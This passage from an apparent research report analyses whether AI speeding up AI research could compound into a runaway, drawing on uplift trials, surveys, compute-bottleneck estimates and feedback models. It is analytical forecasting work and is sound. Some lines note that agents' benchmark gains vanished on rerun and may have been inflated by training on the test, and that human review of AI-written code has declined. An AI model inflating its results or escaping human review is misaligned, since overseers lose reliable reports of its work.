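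Some of that increase would have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI with the output of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept growing with practice. The gain from adoption was 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, too small to distinguish from chance. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

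The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, as the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The company thus avoided the bottleneck mostly by letting people check less. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that measure would miss slower damage.

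Projects closer to AI development show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Over time, human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines on both human-written code and code with traces of AI. People were also less likely to review code with traces of AI at all than human-written code, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

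A company can relax review if it accepts the risk, but it can't so easily do without research judgement, the sense of which ideas are worth testing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI lacks this "taste", running more AI systems adds less and less to research. Few benchmarks test for taste. Chan and colleagues think people's work may shift towards verifying that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. People would then still be a bottleneck, even if AI became good at generating ideas.

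### Adding computing power

Research output depends on computing power as well as labour. A standard way to represent this is to give each input a weight:

research output = computing power^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) derives the weights on computing power and labour from spending. Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend 59% to 75% of their research money on computing power and the rest on researchers. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should equal its weight, so computing power gets about two-thirds and labour about one-third.

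If the number of chips stays the same, 1.29 times as much research labour gives 1.29^(1/3), or about 1.09, times as much research output. Doubling the output would take eight times as much labour.

Software that improves 9% faster speeds up overall AI progress by only about 4% if half of that progress comes from better software, meaning algorithms and training methods, and half from more training compute. The table traces three coding gains through each step to AI progress. All the numbers are illustrative.

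| Coding uplift | Speed of research work (coding was 30%) | Research output (same chips, labour weight one-third) | Pace of AI progress (half from software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.05x | 1.02x | 1.01x |
| 4x | 1.29x | 1.09x | 1.04x |
| Unlimited | 1.43x | 1.13x | 1.06x |

On these assumptions, modest coding uplift would not show up in any measure of AI progress, and even perfect coding would barely show. Yet METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, either AI is doing much more for Anthropic than speeding up coding, or computing power limits research less than a two-thirds weight implies. The difference matters because help that has spread beyond coding could keep spreading, whereas a weaker limit from computing power would let any further gain in labour speed up research more.

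### Can labour replace computing power?

The weighted formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and computing power. If the elasticity is below 1, the gains from extra labour eventually reach a limit that only more chips can raise. If it is above 1, labour can increasingly replace chips, for example because careful design reduces the number of experiments needed.

The next table shows how much the elasticity matters. It keeps the number of chips and the starting weights fixed and changes only the amount of research labour. The last column uses an estimate of 2.58 from the study described below the table.

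| Research labour | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29x | 1.00x | 1.08x | 1.09x | 1.09x |
| 10x | 1.00x | 1.43x | 2.15x | 3.2x |
| 1,000x | 1.00x | 1.50x | 10x | 174x |

The last three columns are almost identical with 1.29 times the labour, but they range from a 50% gain to a 174-fold gain with a thousand times the labour, which might mean a large workforce of AI researchers. An official could therefore measure coding uplift and its effect on research perfectly and still not know whether limited computing power will stop a later acceleration. Only an elasticity close to zero would be noticeable early, because even the first gains in labour would then achieve almost nothing.

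Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies have spent their money. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the past decade. If computing power and researchers are substitutes, companies should have bought far more computing power per employee. If they are complements, the ratio should have changed less. Whitfill and Wu collected wages, headcounts, chip prices and training data for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

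In the main model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. If this estimate is right, the two are strong substitutes.

But a researcher may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those tests become more expensive as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated an alternative model that replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

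The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions, and there are arguments for both. The main model relies on better data. However, adding the size of training runs to the calculation reversed the answer, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

The alternative model has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was one-third of training computing at every company in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They measure the number of near-frontier experiments as research computing divided by training computing, so their assumption holds constant the quantity whose effect they want to estimate. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong.

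The main result is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the elasticity came out at 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements. Using only the years from 2020 gave 1.49, with a margin of error that included values below 1. Some of the wages and the mix of chips are guesses, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Better company records would fix some of these problems, but training runs grew throughout the decade in which computing power became cheaper, so the effects of the two would still be hard to separate.

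### Ways round the limit

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) applies to AI the elasticities between labour and physical capital that economists have measured in other industries. These range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If the two inputs have equal weight, these values would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace, however many highly capable AI researchers were added. Epoch AI had used an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that runaway progress would soon stall. That estimate implies a cap of about six times today's pace.

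Davidson finds a cap below ten implausible, because AI research offers ways to save computing power that a factory lacks. A large workforce of AI researchers could test ideas on smaller models, stop failing experiments early, choose better experiments and make every piece of software more efficient. Experiments also need less computing power as algorithms improve. If training a model to a given level takes half the computing power, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level with the same chips.

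This last argument fails if progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms increase the effective computing power for research and for the largest training runs by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments researchers can run stays the same. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing power, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

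The historical point is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, under which fewer experiments would have slowed progress. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, since the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for the fewer experiments. The argument also depends on an accurate record of how fast algorithms improved, and Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for steady software progress quite weak.

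Davidson also doubts that estimates from other industries can be extrapolated to AI research, because they typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company. Firms that suddenly gain labour also do better once they have reorganised to use it, which might take people years but AI systems only days.

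Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computing power would hardly slow research until total research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that, despite this bottleneck, software improvements alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He argues that small experiments are informative about large models, and he relies on his own and other researchers' sense of what unlimited talent could achieve. Those who expect a tighter bottleneck argue that ideas need testing near full scale, and they rely on figures from other industries. Neither side has measured how research progresses when labour is abundant but chips are scarce.

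Chips that run AI researchers are also unavailable for experiments, and more capable AI can cost more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on the main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. If AI research follows a similar path, companies will have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

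Training is a further limit, because an improved method strengthens the AI workforce only once it is used in a model, and a new generation can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs as well as experiments. A company could shorten its runs by training smaller models, but it would give up some of the capability a longer run would bring.

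Data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides of this question, including an argument that most algorithmic progress lets companies get more out of the data they already have. If progress has instead come mainly from better data, Ho and Whitfill would put less weight on a software-driven runaway.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to replace some of this guesswork. A company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, Davidson's workarounds would look much more realistic. The company would also have to check that methods discovered on small models still work on the largest ones. This check requires enough computing power for a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it.

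## Judging whether the gains will compound or level off

Even if faster coding speeds up AI progress, the speed-up may happen only once. In a runaway, each improvement in AI must help produce another at least as large. Economists have tried to turn this requirement into quantities that AI companies could measure.

### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues express the requirement as a product of three terms:

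return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Research effort combines human researchers, AI systems that do research, and the computing power for experiments.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. As far as Cunningham and colleagues can tell, research effort has too, so they set the return at 1.

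The term for how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency comes from Epoch AI's data on how ECI scores rise with training compute. Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, so multiplying it by e (about 2.72) adds about 6.5. Assuming a better algorithm raises the score as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute, the term is about 6.5.

There is almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the response would have to be for the product to reach 1. Each ECI point would have to add about 15% to research effort, because 1 × 0.154 × 6.5 = 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

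The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4x. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The product is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

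With a product of 0.56, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI score by 0.065 points. That adds 0.56% to research effort, which eventually adds another 0.56% to efficiency. This second gain produces a further 0.32%, and so on. Each gain is smaller than the last, and together they add up to about 2.3%, so feedback more than doubles the original improvement.

Feedback this weak could still produce the fourth milestone, a sustained, AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress. In the simplest version of the model, if outside inputs grow steadily and the product is 0.5, progress settles at twice the pace it would have without feedback. The doubling that METR reported at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a product well below 1.

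### How firm the calculation is

Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough and consider the 4x figure very likely too high. That figure also came from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used to measure the 16-point gap. More importantly, the 4x figure measures uplift in people's work, but research effort also includes computing power. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in the earlier illustration, a 4x uplift multiplies research effort by only 1.59, or about 3% per point, and the product falls to 0.19.

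Other uncertainties could raise the result. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year dates from 2024 and covers pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. One estimate for the whole process of building a model is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1. Each ECI point would then need to add only about 7% to research effort, and the reported 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

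Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless algorithmic efficiency accelerated too, faster growth in effort would mean a lower return on that effort.

The 6.5 figure depends on better algorithms fully substituting for more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress brought larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. If the best new algorithms help only at ever larger scales, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon stop benefiting from them. However, companies may have found such algorithms because they were planning larger runs. If chips were scarce, they might look for algorithms that work better in small runs.

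With so many uncertain inputs, the 0.56 is weak evidence that the condition does not hold today. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure, above all how much each new model adds to research effort.

### Why the slope matters more than the level

The product depends on how fast uplift is rising as models improve. We can't infer much about that rate from an uplift of 4x alone, because a company can reach 4x by different paths. The table compares three illustrative histories, each covering 16 ECI points and ending at 4x. Like the main calculation, it treats uplift as if it were growth in research effort.

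| How uplift reached 4x | Uplift 4 points ago | Product over the last 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Even growth throughout | 2.8x | 0.56 |
| Slow growth, then fast | 2x | 1.13 |
| Fast growth, then none | 4x | 0 |

In the second history, uplift doubled over four points, so its logarithm rose by ln 2 / 4 = 0.173 per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives 1.13, so the feedback would already be self-sustaining. In the third, the newest models add nothing to research effort and the feedback has stopped. A trigger set at an uplift of 4x would fire in all three cases.

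Cunningham and colleagues think the response of research effort is probably growing. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points could understate the current response.

The slope is harder to measure than the level because it requires two estimates of uplift, and the errors in both affect the result. Suppose the true values are 2x and 4x, as in the second history, and each estimate may be too high or too low by a factor of 1.25. The calculated product could then be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.85. A better approach would be a randomised trial that gives comparable researchers models of different capability and measures the difference in their output directly.

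### Two related measures

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition from the mathematics of stability. His "recursive reproduction number" works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. A small improvement grows over successive rounds of development if the number is above 1 and dies away if it is below:

reproduction number = gain in research productivity × share of that gain passed on / rate at which research gets harder

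The share passed on is the fraction of the potential gain that reaches the next model after testing, integration and training. If AI-generated ideas would make research 30% more productive per unit of capability, but only half of that gain reaches the next model, the effective gain is 15%. If research becomes 20% harder over the same unit, the reproduction number is 15/20, or 0.75. A company could raise the reproduction number above 1 without better ideas, by improving how it tests and adopts them.

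Burtsev shows that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Hiring more people and buying more chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Conversely, the number could rise just above 1 years before an official saw any acceleration, because an improvement must pass through a whole development cycle before it helps to produce the next. With a cycle of six months and a reproduction number of 1.1, the extra progress from an improvement would take at least 3.6 years to double, however many researchers there were.

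The model also shows why looking at each company separately may be misleading. For example, one unit of improvement at either of two companies might lead to 0.7 units of further improvement at that company and, through published research or shared tools, 0.4 units at the other. Neither company reaches the threshold of 1 alone, but together they reach 1.1. Burtsev had no measurements of the main quantities and chose the values in his scenarios for illustration, so they can't be used to estimate how close any real company is to the threshold.

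Forethought focuses on the return to research, which Eth and Davidson define as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They assume AI already does all the research. Better software then enlarges the AI workforce in the same proportion, so progress accelerates if the return is above 1.

If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the return is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the next three take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. With a return of 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next three take 41 days, 55 days and 74 days. Progress slows in the second case, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, so institutions might not have time to adapt even if the gains level off.

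Forethought draws its evidence from Epoch AI's estimates of how research effort has translated into better algorithms. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. These figures measure efficiency and leave out much of the progress in what AI can do, so Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4.

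They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed. Past researchers had more computing power every year and could look for easy improvements at scales nobody had tried. With a fixed number of chips, that source of improvements would disappear. The final range includes 1, so it doesn't settle whether the gains from fully automated research would compound or level off.

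### Growth spurts

The feedback can also change as progress continues. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways self-sustaining acceleration could turn out to be a temporary "growth spurt".

One reason the gains might level off is that AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two components, each using 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55, and training becomes 1.82 times as efficient. By Amdahl's law, no improvement to that component alone can make training more than twice as efficient.

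The feedback weakens long before that limit. At the start, a 1% saving on the improved component cuts the total cost by 0.5%. Once the component is ten times as efficient, the same saving cuts the total by only 0.09%. If the product of the three terms was 1.5 at the start, it would fall to 1 once the component was twice as efficient. Training as a whole would then be only 1.33 times as efficient as at the start.

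The other possibility is that there is little room left for improvement. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, the best possible version is only twice as fast. Other parts of AI development have much more room. By one measure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 since 2019.

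The distinction matters to an official interpreting a slowdown. A spurt that ends because AI has not improved a parallel component can resume as soon as a new model can work on that component. A low ceiling on a task is permanent, though progress can continue elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making finished models run faster, and least where they take many, such as designing a new type of model.

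Acceleration could also be confined to certain abilities. AI might improve rapidly at optimising algorithms but less at work that is harder to check. An index of benchmarks could then rise faster and faster while AI's usefulness in much of the economy grew slowly.

### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why progress might repeatedly jump and then stall. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, slowly. An AI agent works faster but can reach only those below a certain height. In the simplest version of the model, the share of apples left is

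λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, H and A are spending on human and agent effort, and h and a are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Spending on agents appears only in the part of the formula for low apples. However much a company spends on agents, the high apples remain until people pick them.

Suppose a problem has 100 possible improvements and agents can find 40 of them. They quickly find those 40, and running them again achieves nothing. If the next generation can find 55, it adds 15 more and stops. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem as far as a week to a month of professional work would. Two agents would not double that progress, because they would find the same improvements.

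In the model, gains can accelerate if the apples that agents pick make the next generation taller. If one generation gains 10 centimetres of reach and the extra apples add 8 centimetres to the next, later gains shrink at the same rate, to 6.4, 5.1 and so on, and the total never exceeds 50 centimetres. If the extra apples add 12 centimetres instead, each gain is larger than the last. The outcome depends on how many apples hang just above the current reach, which nobody can count in advance.

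METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then gave agents large budgets and looked for the level of spending at which people would have made the same progress for the same money. This level, the "expenditure horizon", was between $0 and $3,000, though total spending exceeded $10,000. At $3,000, the agents' gain was little more than a 1% speed-up.

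The older models in the test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains before levelling off. The apple-picking model predicts this pattern, in which each generation of models reaches its own plateau. However, the experiment covered one small problem and measured agents working alone, and people working with agents might achieve much more. The developers may also have trained their models on this competition, which could have inflated the agents' results.

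Flat stretches like these may not show up in overall AI progress. Cunningham and Shetty note that companies release models often, and that each human discovery can give agents new things to improve. A series of small jumps can therefore look like a smooth line.

### Automation that did not run away

Compilers are an early example of software speeding up the production of software. A compiler translates a high-level programming language, which people can read, into machine instructions that programmers once wrote by hand. In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. That is more than Anthropic's staff reported for Claude.

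Compilers also help programmers build new compilers, but the fivefold gain did not lead to another. Brooks argued that better languages had removed much of the difficulty of expressing a program and left the difficulty of deciding what it should do. In the late 1990s, Todd Proebsting of Microsoft estimated that advances in compiler optimisation doubled the speed of programs only about every 18 years, or roughly 4% a year.

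Neural architecture search came closer to automating AI research. In 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a system in which one neural network proposed designs for others and learned from how well they performed. It tried 12,800 designs, using up to 800 graphics processors at once. On a standard image-recognition test, the best design had an error rate of 3.65%, which was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the previous best model of a similar type, and it ran 5% faster.

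Later versions of the search needed far less computing power and found better designs for image recognition, but they only combined parts that people had chosen. Human researchers designed the transformer, the most important new architecture of 2017 and the basis of today's language models. The search had automated one research task, combining existing parts, while people still had to invent new ones.

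AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a fuller example of AI improving its own development. It uses Google's Gemini models to write and improve programs, including programs for training Gemini. According to figures cited by Cunningham and Shetty, it made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power through better scheduling. Google DeepMind reported that the faster code cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The overall saving was smaller because that code accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. With a response of 6.5, a 1% gain in training efficiency adds less than a tenth of an ECI point.

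Public evidence on what followed is mixed. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. It found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and the discovery of mathematical results somewhat, but it found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, the type of discovery most relevant to AlphaEvolve. METR cautions that AI companies may be making discoveries they do not disclose.

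Each of the older tools could do only one job. A compiler could not decide what a program should do, and architecture search could not design experiments. Today's AI systems do many kinds of research work, and each generation can do more kinds than the last. The bottleneck that stopped earlier tools may therefore be only temporary for AI.

### Plateaus that ended

In late 2024, The Information and Reuters reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller improvements. Companies then made rapid progress with reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem before answering. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and attributed the acceleration to these models. It fitted several types of curve to past results and compared how well each predicted results left out of the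 fitting. The earlier reports may have been right about pretraining, but other parts of AI development more than made up for any slowdown there.

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted another round of claims that progress was slowing. Cal Newport's New Yorker essay *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* was one of the best known. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, 24 points more than GPT-4 had scored in March 2023 but only about 8 more than OpenAI's o1, released eight months earlier. Frequent releases had split a large improvement into small steps, which may be one reason GPT-5 disappointed people.

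Later scores do not support the claims of a slowdown. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, so the best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5. That is about 16 points a year, compared with about 10 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

This record is not evidence of a runaway either. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, close to its earlier estimate of 15. Progress sped up in 2024 and then continued at a roughly steady pace, while companies kept adding chips and staff. A growth spurt or a feedback product below 1 would produce this kind of change from one steady pace to a higher one. It might also be the start of an acceleration too slow to distinguish from a straight line.

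### Reading an apparent plateau

A plateau is good evidence that the current generation of models is near its limit on a particular task, but much weaker evidence about the next generation. In the illustrative example, an observer who has seen AI lead a quarter of research work puts the probability of a runaway at 44%. Suppose gains from the newest model then level off, which has a probability of 0.8 if no runaway is coming and 0.4 if one is. The probability of a runaway falls from 44% to 28%. If two successive generations had stalled at the same point, with a probability of 0.6 if no runaway is coming and 0.1 if one is, it would fall to 12% instead.

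A stall is evidence that the gains are leveling off only if the research itself has stalled. Benchmark scores stop rising once models answer nearly every question correctly, even if their other abilities are still improving. Public results may also flatten because a company has stopped publishing its methods.

A slowdown is most informative when it affects a bottleneck, for example if several generations of models fail to improve at choosing experiments. Even then, a new research method could remove the bottleneck. Burtsev's model allows for several bursts of self-amplification, each beginning with a breakthrough and ending as research gets harder.

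The most informative test would give successive models the same unsolved research problem, starting point and budget. If every model's results levelled off at the same point, the task would probably have a ceiling or require something that AI still lacks. If each model's results levelled off at a higher point than the last, progress would be continuing, and whether the improvements grew or shrank from one generation to the next would be early evidence of whether the gains were compounding.

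## Reading uplift studies and company figures

To judge whether the gains will compound, an official needs to know how much AI speeds up the people who develop it. Researchers have run trials and surveys, mostly among technical workers outside the AI companies, and the companies publish figures about themselves. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up. They cover different people, tools and dates, and often measure different things.

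### METR's 2025 trial

The slowdown comes from a randomised trial of the AI tools available between February and June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly work on large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

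Each programmer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they were free to use any tool, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

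The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. In the milestones' terms, that is a coding uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer, which just excludes zero effect.

The programmers did not notice the slowdown. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

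Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, using interviews, surveys and screen recordings. They found evidence for five:

- The programmers expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help.
- They already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex, and the programmers reported that AI worked worse in them.
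- The tools were unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
- AI did not know the unwritten conventions of each project.

The evidence was mixed or unclear for nine other explanations. For example, some programmers thought they had overused AI because they were in an experiment, but they slowed down about as much as the rest. There was evidence against the remaining six, including cheating, unfamiliar editing software and outdated models. The trial was too small to establish how much any one explanation contributed.

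The result is good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed these programmers on these tasks, but it does not show that AI slowed programmers in general. Becker and colleagues point out that AI could still have brought large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. A later study by He and colleagues fits that suggestion, since AI helped much more with newer code than with old. Staff at AI companies also write a lot of new experimental code and can use models that nobody else has. Most importantly, the trial could not measure the effect of later tools, and Becker and colleagues expected that better ones might soon speed up even these programmers.

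### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates correspond to uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both intervals include no effect.

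In February 2026, METR concluded that these numbers were unreliable and probably too low. More programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive.

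A trial can understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and half the time on the other four, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.4, a saving of 23%. If the programmer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

Timing the work had also become difficult. Some participants started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they could not easily report how long the first task had taken. Others abandoned tasks when they were not allowed to use AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned without it. Some said the quality of the finished code differed depending on whether they had used AI, so the time saved did not measure AI's full effect.

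*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates an average speed-up of 6%. The estimate is 12% for tasks on which programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the programmer who appeared to gain most. These differences support METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the average. But nobody can calculate the effect on tasks that programmers never submitted, and the 25% figure is probably partly luck because it is the highest of many noisy individual estimates.

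METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. Together, the two trials suggest that the effect moved from a slowdown towards a speedup, but they do not establish whether programmers had reached an uplift of 1.2x by early 2026.

### Asking people about speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording.

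Gains in speed and gains in the value of output can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but isn't very important to the project. Suppose a researcher works 160 hours a month. With AI, she finishes core work that would otherwise have taken 200 hours and builds dashboards that would have taken 280. She has done 480 hours' worth of work in 160 hours, a 3x speedup. If an hour of dashboard work is worth a quarter as much as an hour of core work, her output is worth 200 + 70 = 270 hours of core work, or about 1.7x the 160 hours of core work she would have done without AI.

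METR considers value closer to what matters for AI research, but it is harder to judge. Seven respondents answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could check public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowing how wrong people had been in the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may also be unusually keen on AI.

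Survey respondents recalled a 1.3x gain in value for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the trial involved different people and measured time rather than value. Programmers in the trial believed their uplift was 1.25x when it was actually 0.84x, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overstated theirs as much, their 2x figure for March 2026 would really be about 1.3x. No study has shown whether the error has stayed the same size, and better tools may have brought the true uplift closer to what people already believed.

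METR recommends that companies running such surveys ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than people judging their own work.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic's figures come from inside an AI company, where uplift matters most to whether a runaway happens. The table shows what each figure counts and how it could rise without an equal speedup in research.

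| Anthropic's figure | What it counts | Why it could overstate the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Lines in production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | Claude may write longer code, or code that nobody needed much |
| Engineers merge 8x as much code (second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024) | Lines per engineer per day | The same reasons |
| Staff produce 4x as much (March 2026) | The median estimate of 130 research staff | People may misjudge how they would have worked without AI |
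| Claude leads 26% of research work (August 2026) | Work that AI mostly completes from a high-level prompt | Staff may add new work that is easy to delegate |

The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only code merged into production. When chief executive Dario Amodei endorsed the 90% figure, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share of merged lines nearer 50%. Redwood Research thought the share might be close to 90% if all useful code were counted, including scripts that run only once. At that time, whether Anthropic had passed the second milestone, AI writing most of a developer's code, could depend on the definition used.

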